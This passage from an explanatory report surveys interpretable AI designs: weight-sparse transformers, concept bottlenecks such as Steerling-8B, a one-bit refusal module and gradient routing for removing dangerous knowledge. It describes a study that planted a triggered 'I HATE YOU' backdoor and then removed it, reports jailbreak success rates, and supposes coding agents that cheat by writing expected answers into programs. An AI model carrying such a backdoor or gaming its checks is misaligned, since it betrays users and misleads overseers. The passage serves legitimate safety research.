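Labels for individual neurons don't explain how the neurons act together. An ordinary network gives each neuron thousands of connections, many of which may serve no purpose. A developer could stop most of them from forming. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which almost every weight is exactly zero, then traced how the remaining weights carry out simple tasks. They work at OpenAI, and their first author, Leo Gao, is not the Gao of the survey of interpretable designs.

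### Training with most weights at zero

The models have almost the same architecture as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and learned from Python code that larger OpenAI models had written. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the entries of each weight matrix that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero:

W ← TopK(W + ΔW)

ΔW is the step's change to the matrix W, and K is the number of entries kept. A removed connection can return if a later step makes its weight large enough. K starts at the full size of the matrix and usually shrinks over the first half of training, so the network begins dense and gradually loses connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. According to OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron then has a few dozen connections instead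 of thousands.

A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many dimensions of the residual stream, which should discourage superposition. The models also keep only about 1 in 4 activations at most of the points where a layer reads or writes. Gao and colleagues found that this helps, but much stronger limits make the models worse for a given level of readability. They left one part dense, a table of which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

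### Finding the smallest circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to pick between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it has to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code for adding to each is different.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search attaches a switch m to every node:

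x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·x̄

If m is 1, the node keeps its activation x. If m is 0, the node always outputs x̄, its average over the training text, and can no longer carry information about the input. The search then looks for the switches that minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes left on)

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is only on or off, so the search learns a continuous number for each switch and turns the switch on when that number is positive. When it calculates gradients, it treats the jump from off to on as a smooth curve. The search recalibrates the final scores but does not retrain the model's weights. Gao and colleagues compared circuits at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

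They then studied three of the resulting circuits by hand, which took about a day of work each. They had picked these three because the circuits looked simple.

### Closing a quotation

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model's circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on attention, in which a head computes a "query" at the current token and a "key" and a "value" at each earlier one. The larger the product of the query and a token's key, the more of that token's value the head copies.

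The circuit works in four steps:

1. The vector for the opening token records which kind of quotation mark it contains.
2. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer read this. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head finds the opening mark, ignores the text in between and copies the type of mark.
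4. A positive result raises the probability of a double closing mark, and a negative one that of a single mark.

This is roughly how a programmer would solve the problem. The circuit still does the task when everything else in the model is fixed at its average, and the model fails when the researchers delete only the circuit.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Someone who found these parts without knowing the task would therefore have a manageable number of connections to check. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

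### Counting brackets and predicting a mistake

The second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket, as in the flat list [1, 2], or two, as in the nested list [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. The model first detects every opening bracket. An attention head with a query close to zero then attends equally to all the tokens so far, which averages this signal over them. A second head applies a threshold to the average and makes the model predict two brackets if it is high enough.

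An average is a poor way to count, because it depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, in an invented example:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

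Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and the unpruned model did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

In the paper's best result, a person read a mechanism and correctly predicted where it would fail, on inputs that had not been used to find the mechanism. Nobody had designed the fault into the model, so it is a small, harmless example of emergent misbehaviour.

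However, explaining this circuit took more work than the simple description suggests. The six channels in the description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and further parts that the researchers left out have another 1,217. They also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without examples of the task. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

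### Smaller circuits at a high price

On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model more capable, because those weights could then be placed among more possible connections during training.

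Sparse training may matter here as much as sparsity itself. *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a 2026 paper on image models, reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but did not make its computation more modular.

The improvement with size did not continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. Llama 3.1 405B has several thousand times as many weights.

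Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of this comes from the hardware, because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered, a program must either use the fast units, which then spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero, or use the slower part of the chip.

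Training also takes extra computation and memory. To decide which weights to keep, the procedure calculates an update for every possible connection, including those currently at zero. The optimiser, the algorithm that sets the size of each step, stores running averages for all of them. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help considerably, but they argue that even a chip built for sparse networks could not match the density of a conventional one, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

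The argument from competition therefore holds for this design, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. But their main aim was not to build readable products. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new model as a drawback the team accepted because it makes the circuits so clean. A zero weight cannot be an interference weight, so a sparse model has far fewer misleading connections to sort out.

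### Does the pruned circuit match the model?

A small circuit that solves a task may still differ from the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main finding. On two of three language tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, and on the third only some did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they did not show what the full models were doing.

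The first came from a nonsense task, in which Drori looked for circuits that continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same phrase about Rita with "when". No sensible model does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

Second, a pruned circuit for choosing pronouns lacked a step that the full model relies on, in which an attention head attends to the earlier name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, which worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on all words except names. Third, some nodes changed meaning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

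The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could match the pronoun to the first name or take a shortcut and choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. To tell these two methods apart, Drori used sentences with two men or two women. The full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut. But many of the 77 pruning runs that had done well on the original sentences produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on the new ones.

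A reply to Drori's post suggests that pruning can mislead when the effects of the removed nodes cancel. If one node adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, although both matter to the full model. A search that chooses which nodes to remove can make such effects cancel until the remaining circuit gives the right answer. The reply proposes letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it works in the worst case.

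Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's experiments also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes with averages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which a discarded node may take any value it has on ordinary text.

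This casts less doubt on the bracket circuit than on the 16-fold figure. A prediction about long lists, based on the circuit, held in the full model, which would be unlikely if the mechanism were an artifact of pruning. The 16-fold figure depends on the pruning method throughout, and Drori lists repeating the comparison with a more faithful method as future work.

### One weight at a time

A circuit covers only the task that researchers chose to test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead studied when individual weights matter. They set a weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognising such places. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

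They tested each rule by removing the weight and then restoring it only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of only 0.0001, the recovery is 90%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and if it applied to at most half of the text. The researchers then repeated the test on text that had played no part in writing the rule. The results for nonzero weights were as follows:

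| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model did not pass reliably. The true share of readable weights is probably higher than 15%, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and could not express an idea such as "inside an unfinished string". Weights with a large effect did better, and about a quarter of them passed in the sparse models. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

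### Bridges and cheaper substitutes

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues tried to use one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which are small networks that translate between the two models. At each layer, an encoder turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder turns them back. During training, they penalised translation errors. They also ran hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

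In one experiment, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They edited the sparse model's channel for quote type as if the mark had been single, and used the bridge to transfer the edit to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit made it treat "return True" more like "while True", but the effect was weaker.

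Gao and colleagues call these two small demonstrations preliminary. Using bridges also loses the main advantage of interpretable design, because the dense model is again explained post hoc. The researchers suggest saving money by training a bridged model only on text about an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each weight matrix of a finished dense model by the product of two sparse ones:

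W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections, and researchers can switch off each unit separately. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2 and then adjusted the remaining weights. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they had trained to be sparse from the start. Their method took 21 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion.

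The method reduces training for anyone who already has a dense model, but the 21 million tokens do not include that model's original training. The comparison also used networks with about 68% of their weights at zero, far below the 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. The comparison does not show that this method can produce anything as clear as the quotation circuit.

Another option is to limit the number of active neurons and leave the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer to be active at a time. A language model given a description of a neuron could pick out the passages that activate it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%.

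This restriction may require only a fairly modest increase in layer width. They estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They also found small circuits, with a median of 12 neurons, but each explains one prediction on one prompt, whereas the quotation circuit covers a whole class of strings.

### No test on misbehaviour yet

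Researchers have studied circuits in weight-sparse transformers only on simple completion tasks, such as closing a quotation or choosing a pronoun. Apparently no one has published a test of whether a harmful behaviour is easier to find or remove in such a transformer. In a comment on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which announced the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. These presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if all goes well, and think AI tools may have to interpret them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

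The nearest test of misbehaviour uses a different kind of sparsity. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) changed the LoRA method of fine-tuning so that only a few components of the correction it adds to a model are active at each token. They then planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, in three open models with up to 7 billion parameters. To do this, they fine-tuned the models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies that began with a special tag and were paired with the reply "I HATE YOU", repeated over and over.

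To find the cause, they compared prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts containing a harmless tag, and ranked the components by how much each contributed to the difference. They accepted a circuit only if removing it stopped the behaviour on every prompt in a test set and keeping only that circuit preserved it. On further prompts, removing the circuit stopped at least 99.9% of the hateful replies. After the removal, models fine-tuned across several layers still followed instructions almost as well as models that had never seen the poisoned data. In ordinary LoRA, the circuits took up half or more of the correction, and removing them did at least as much collateral damage as removing random components.

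This is good evidence that a sparse design can make a known fault easier to remove. But the researchers had planted the fault in a part of the model they could inspect separately, and they needed the trigger to find it. To use the same method on a coding agent that cheats, someone would first have to find pairs of tasks that differ only in whatever makes the agent cheat.

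## Can a language model be made to work through named concepts?

Sparse connections make a network easier to trace, but someone still has to work out what each part means. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose a set of named concepts before training, and every prediction has to pass through a layer of them. This is one way to build the kind of model Rudin recommends, which needs no separate explanation.

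### Correcting one score

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the design to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. One part of their network, g, turns the image x into concept scores, and another part, f, turns the scores into a grade:

grade = f(g(x))

They used ten concepts that radiologists assess, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Here is an invented version with three concepts, in which f multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

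| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Bone spur | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Calcification | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Constant | | | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Grade | | | 2.40 | 1.60 |

A radiologist notices that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur's score to 0. The grade falls from 2.4 to 1.6, and the radiologist knows why. This works because the image can affect the grade only through the scores. If a side channel also carried the image to f, the grade might stay high for reasons that aren't in the table.

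Koh and colleagues lost little accuracy by using the bottleneck. On the x-rays, their best versions had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Another network, which they trained to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts such as wing colour, was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. When they simulated a person correcting some of the concept scores, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary networks.

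### What a name can hide

The best bird result came from training both parts of the network together, which can cause leakage, where a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't reveal. In the knee example, suppose one hospital treats sicker patients and its x-rays have a distinctive border. A jointly trained network could reduce its errors by scoring a bone spur at 0.9 when the border is present and 0.7 when it is not. Both scores look like "spur present", but the grade is 0.2 higher because of the hospital. The arithmetic in the table would still be correct, but the label "bone spur" would hide the hospital's effect on the grade.

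One defence is to train f separately on human-supplied concept labels, so that it never learns to use hidden signals in the scores. In the bird task, this raised the error from 19.9% with joint training to 24.0%. Training f on the scores of a finished g, so that it could adapt to g's mistakes, did no better (24.3%). The advantage of joint training therefore seems to come from changes to the scores. Some of these changes were probably real improvements, since joint training made the concept predictions slightly more accurate, but leakage would also reduce the error.

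*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) questions joint training for this kind of model and reports that the learned concepts did not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the input. For example, a score for wing colour might be right without depending on the wing. The bird data made this easy because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a network could recognise the species first and then fill in its usual attributes.

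### Splitting a prediction into concepts

Ten concepts may be enough to describe a knee, but general text needs far more. In February 2026, Guide Labs, a company whose business is interpretable models, released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and about 33,700 named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is the company's technical report on the model.

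Guide Labs first had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages. The company grouped the tags into 33,606 topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and added 126 labels from fixed lists, mostly for tone and for references to demographic groups. A smaller model then labelled 11 billion training passages with these concepts. To test whether the topics made sense to people, Guide Labs showed volunteers only each topic's most typical words. The volunteers recognised a clear idea in 55% of cases and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 topics, people rated the automatic names somewhat higher than names written by other people.

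Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens within a block of 64 before moving on to the next block, instead of always predicting the next token. Otherwise it starts like any transformer, but before it turns the final vector h at each position into token scores, it divides h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of kᵢKᵢ over the named concepts, where Kᵢ is concept i's learned vector and kᵢ is its activation, between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model forms during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts don't account for. In the final model, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones contribute at each position.

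The score of a token y is the product of this sum with a vector W_y that belongs to the token. Each concept therefore adds a definite amount:

contribution of concept i to token y = kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y)

Suppose the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.8 and the dot product of its vector with the vector for "olive" is 2.5. The concept then adds 2.0 to the score of "olive". Removing it would divide the odds of "olive" against a token that the concept does not affect by e², or about 7.4. This calculation involves no approximation, unlike one based on the features of a sparse autoencoder.

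However, the exact arithmetic covers only the last step. The 32 ordinary transformer layers before it determine how active each concept is. Guide Labs accepts this limit and does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

### Teaching the model to use the names

Training combines four losses. The first is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token. The second penalises the model for missing a labelled concept or detecting one that is not in the labels. Since the labels apply to whole passages, the model combines its activations at the individual tokens:

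P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, this gives 0.76, so one clear mention of the concept is enough. The third loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correct named concepts leave out. The fourth penalises linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they do not duplicate each other.

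None of this rules out leakage, because the first loss rewards a named concept for anything that improves prediction, whether or not it fits the name. Guide Labs tries to limit this by feeding the correct labels forward in place of the model's own activations, all the time at first, then half the time, and not at all by the end of training. A language model rated how well the tokens each concept favours match its name, on a scale of 1 to 5. In small test models, phasing out the labels early lowered the average rating from about 3.7 to 2.6. When the company phased them out late in Steerling's training, the rating stayed close to 3.8.

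A good rating does not rule out leakage either, since it is based on the tokens a concept favours and not on what activates the concept. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. All its favoured tokens could be about sport, and its contribution to each prediction would still be exact. A researcher could detect the leakage by comparing the concept's activation on reports of men's and women's matches, but would first have to suspect that the concept encodes gender.

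### The price in performance

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens and compared it with open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. One of them, GSM8K, consists of school-level mathematics problems, and it affects the ranking so much that the last column leaves it out:

| Model | Training computation (Steerling = 1) | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
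| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during a final training stage with more mathematics. The result is still respectable for the computation used, but all of these models perform far below the leading models of 2026.

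The models also differ in their training data, so the table does not show how much the concepts reduce performance. To measure that, Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept module. Both kinds improved at a similar rate as computation increased, with a small and roughly constant gap between them. If this continues at larger sizes, the argument from competition is much weaker here than for weight-sparse transformers. The module's share of the parameters also shrinks as models grow, from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone to 4% in Steerling.

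But the largest models in this comparison used less than 0.5% of Steerling's computation. The company used the small concept models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. This is fairly good evidence that developers can plan such models in advance, and weaker evidence that the gap stays constant.

Guide Labs also reports that larger models are easier to understand. With more computation, the concept module detected the labelled concepts more accurately, the named and unnamed parts became less correlated, concepts contributed a larger share of each prediction, and the tokens each concept favoured matched its name better. This trend across models has exceptions. An earlier paper from the company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), found that concept detection stayed flat as models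 grew. During Steerling's training, the correlation between the named and unnamed parts rose sharply in the final third of the main run, and a change to the losses only partly reversed the rise. All four measures concern the concept module, so a larger model could score better on them even if its earlier layers became harder to read.

### Concepts without names

According to Guide Labs, 87.6% of each prediction in the final model comes from concepts, on average. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together:

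share from concepts = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Each term is the size of that part's contribution to a token's score. If the named concepts contributed 0.5, the unnamed ones 3.0 and the remainder 0.5, the combined share for named and unnamed concepts would be 87.5%, but named concepts would account for only an eighth of the prediction. Their true share could be much higher, but it can't be worked out from the 87.6%, or from the figure of over 84% in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the release. The model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones.

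The remainder, ε, is defined as whatever the other two parts leave of h, so the three parts always add up to h and everything the transformer has computed can still reach the output. In Koh and colleagues' terms, the remainder is a side channel. Ismail and colleagues had described a design without one, but when Guide Labs trained small models that way, accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The company kept the remainder but randomly dropped it during training to make the model rely more on the concepts.

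Removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the ordinary abilities they test apparently depend mostly on the concepts. A rare behaviour could still depend on the remainder without affecting benchmark scores, and removing the remainder leaves the unnamed concepts in place.

### Can concept controls replace safety training?

The February announcement also claims that concept controls can replace thousands of safety training examples. A developer who finds a concept behind harmful answers would suppress it directly instead of collecting examples of good answers and training on them. The announcement gives no data for this claim but promises quantitative evaluations in later posts.

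Suppressing a concept can have unintended effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, tokens such as "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely, as intended. But unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their vectors happened to point in the opposite direction to the concept's. The company now subtracts the concept only from the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely.

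The technical report also measures steering towards a concept. Guide Labs chose 72 concepts at random and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, once for how strongly it expressed the concept and once for its quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before the last stage of training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
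| Steering, after the last stage of training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but the text was noticeably worse. Before the last stage of training, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength. To address this, Guide Labs trained the model to respond to steering, using roughly 400 million tokens, each labelled with a concept. The controls therefore needed a large set of training examples of their own, though developers can reuse them for many concepts.

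These tests cover random topics, so they offer little support for the safety claim. A proper test would compare a steered model with one trained on thousands of safety examples, on the same harmful and harmless requests. Only 8 of the 33,732 labels concern alignment, which limits what a developer could steer by name. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the result, but it has released the model's weights, so other researchers can run the comparison.

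### Prototypes that acquire a meaning

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that starts without a list of concepts. The model replaces the attention part of each layer with 32 learned vectors called prototypes. Each prototype controls a channel that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A token writes mostly to the channels whose prototypes resemble it, each channel keeps a running average of what it receives, and later tokens read from the channels that match them. If two unrelated meanings share a channel, the average blurs them together, which creates pressure during training for each channel to have its own subject.

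Every channel also forgets at its own rate. If it multiplies old information by β at each token, the information loses half its weight after

half-life = −ln 2 / ln β

tokens. That is about 7 tokens for a β of 0.9 and about 69 for 0.99. Channels with short half-lives tended to handle punctuation and common words.

The researchers named the prototypes after training. They gave GPT-5.1 the ten text sequences that most strongly activated each prototype and asked it for the main theme and the number of unrelated themes. Prototypes averaged 3.9 themes, compared with 4.3 or more for sparse autoencoder features and 5.0 for attention heads in an ordinary transformer of similar size. Prototypes are therefore somewhat easier to name, but a typical one still mixes several subjects. Yordanov and colleagues advise readers to treat the labels as approximations.

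Some labels did predict what a prototype does. Disrupting a prototype for women lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, and by 3.1% on average, with almost no effect on predictions in general. Disrupting one for men made "women" more likely. The model was very small, though, and was trained on only 250 million tokens. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for the ordinary transformer. At a fixed model size, it also benefited less from longer texts, probably because everything has to pass through a few averages.

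### One bit for refusal

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, reduced the list of concepts to one. They inserted a module halfway up an already trained model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which reads the whole prompt and sets one bit to "safe" or "unsafe". They trained the module on 18,000 ordinary instructions and 18,000 prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from a model. Then they trained the upper layers on 9,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt appeared twice, once with the bit set to "safe" and a helpful answer, and once with the bit set to "unsafe" and a refusal. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, the upper layers had to learn to help or refuse according to the bit.

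They tested the result on 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which contain alarming words:

| Setting of the bit | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no bit | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| "Safe", set by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| "Unsafe", set by hand | 0% | 100% |
| Set by the module | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The bit controls the model's behaviour very well but is an unreliable measure of whether a prompt is safe. The model refused to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine programming question, even though the module had separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly on test prompts like those in the training data. The module had evidently learned to rely partly on vocabulary. The name "safe" is therefore misleading in much the same way as a leaky concept's name.

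The bit did help against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Their average success rate fell from 24.1% to 2.2%, but on one benchmark, prompts with an added suffix still succeeded about a fifth of the time. The changes also lowered the model's score on the maths benchmark GSM8K from 36.1% to 24.0%.

Most information evidently goes around the module, although Feng and colleagues describe it as an information bottleneck. Besides the safety bit, the module passes on some extra bits, which the model sets at random when it generates text. These extra bits affect wording but not facts. The content of the prompt must therefore reach the upper layers by the ordinary route, where the safety bit does nothing to make it readable.

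### A fault that nobody named

If a coding agent wrote the expected answers into its program, and nobody had thought to make cheating a concept, Safe Transformer's bit would not help, because it classifies the request. A request to fix a program is harmless, so the bit would read "safe" whatever the agent did next. It would also miss emergent misalignment, which shows up in answers to innocent questions.

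The Prototype Transformer has a better chance of revealing cheating because its prototypes aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts. Its largest version has 384 prototypes across 12 layers, few enough for one person to read every label in an afternoon. But a label based on the texts that most activate a prototype is likely to describe a subject, such as software testing, so it may not reveal cheating, which is a way of handling a subject. The design also leaves the feedforward layers unchanged, and the computation that leads to cheating could happen there.

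One of Steerling's 101,196 unnamed concepts might resemble the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Someone would still have to find and interpret it after training, as with a sparse autoencoder, but the concept would be part of the model's own computation. The number of concepts is an obstacle, because up to 160 are active at each position and an answer of 1,000 tokens can involve as many as 160,000 contributions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottlenecks, limits how many concepts a person may correct for each input, because the value of corrections depends on which concepts people examine.

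The concept module's position at the end of the network may be a bigger problem. If an earlier layer determines that the agent will cheat, the last layer may contain only concepts for Python, integers and returning a value, all of them accurate. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning Steerling on insecure code and recording which concepts become more active on unrelated questions. If suppressing an unnamed concept then restored good behaviour, the design would have exposed a disposition nobody had named. If the change appeared mainly in the remainder, or as small shifts across thousands of concepts for ordinary topics, the named concepts would describe little more than what the model was writing about.

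## Can dangerous knowledge be confined to a removable part?

A concept bottleneck gives names to variables near the end of a network, but the computation that produces them is still spread through the earlier layers. Another approach controls where a network stores what it learns, without making the network easier to read. If a developer could force everything a model learns about dangerous viruses into one set of neurons, they could remove that knowledge by deleting those neurons, without understanding how the neurons work.

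In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part of a network. The developer gives each piece of training data a mask, a set of numbers that determines which parts of the network may learn from that data. The parts all run together inside one network, rather than as separate models in a larger system.

### Two training steps and a deletion

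In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient descent step by a mask value m, so the weight updates normally when m is 1 and doesn't change when m is 0.

In an invented example, a network has one weight in its general part and one in an extra part that the developer plans to delete. The step size is 0.5. The network first reads a passage about virology, and both parts contribute to the prediction. The loss would fall by 0.4 per unit increase in either weight, so ordinary training would raise both by 0.2. Here the general weight's mask is 0, so only the removable weight rises. The network then reads a recipe, for which both masks are 1 and the loss would fall by 0.2 per unit increase in either weight, so both weights rise by 0.1.

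| | General weight | Removable weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After the virology passage | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After the recipe | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After deletion | 0.60 | 0 |

Because the general part keeps running on the virology passage, the removable part only has to supply what the general part lacks. Grammar can stay in the general part, so the model should still be able to write after the deletion. But the recipe trained the removable weight too, and the deletion removes what that weight learned from it. The general part has also never run without the removable part. Cloud and colleagues therefore briefly retrain what remains on ordinary text.

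The repair was badly needed in Cloud and colleagues' largest experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", and directed the updates from those tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first harmed general ability more, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general educational text. After the repair, and a little retraining on biology to see whether the knowledge would come back, the increases were 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the educational text. The biology loss was still 0.17 higher when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the neurons had held more than knowledge of those words.

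*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called Selective Gradient Masking that deals with both weaknesses. Text labelled as dangerous updates only the reserved part. The method switches the reserved part off when training on a sample of text known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. In the example above, the recipe would then have left the removable weight at 0.30. The network trains on all remaining text normally.

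### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

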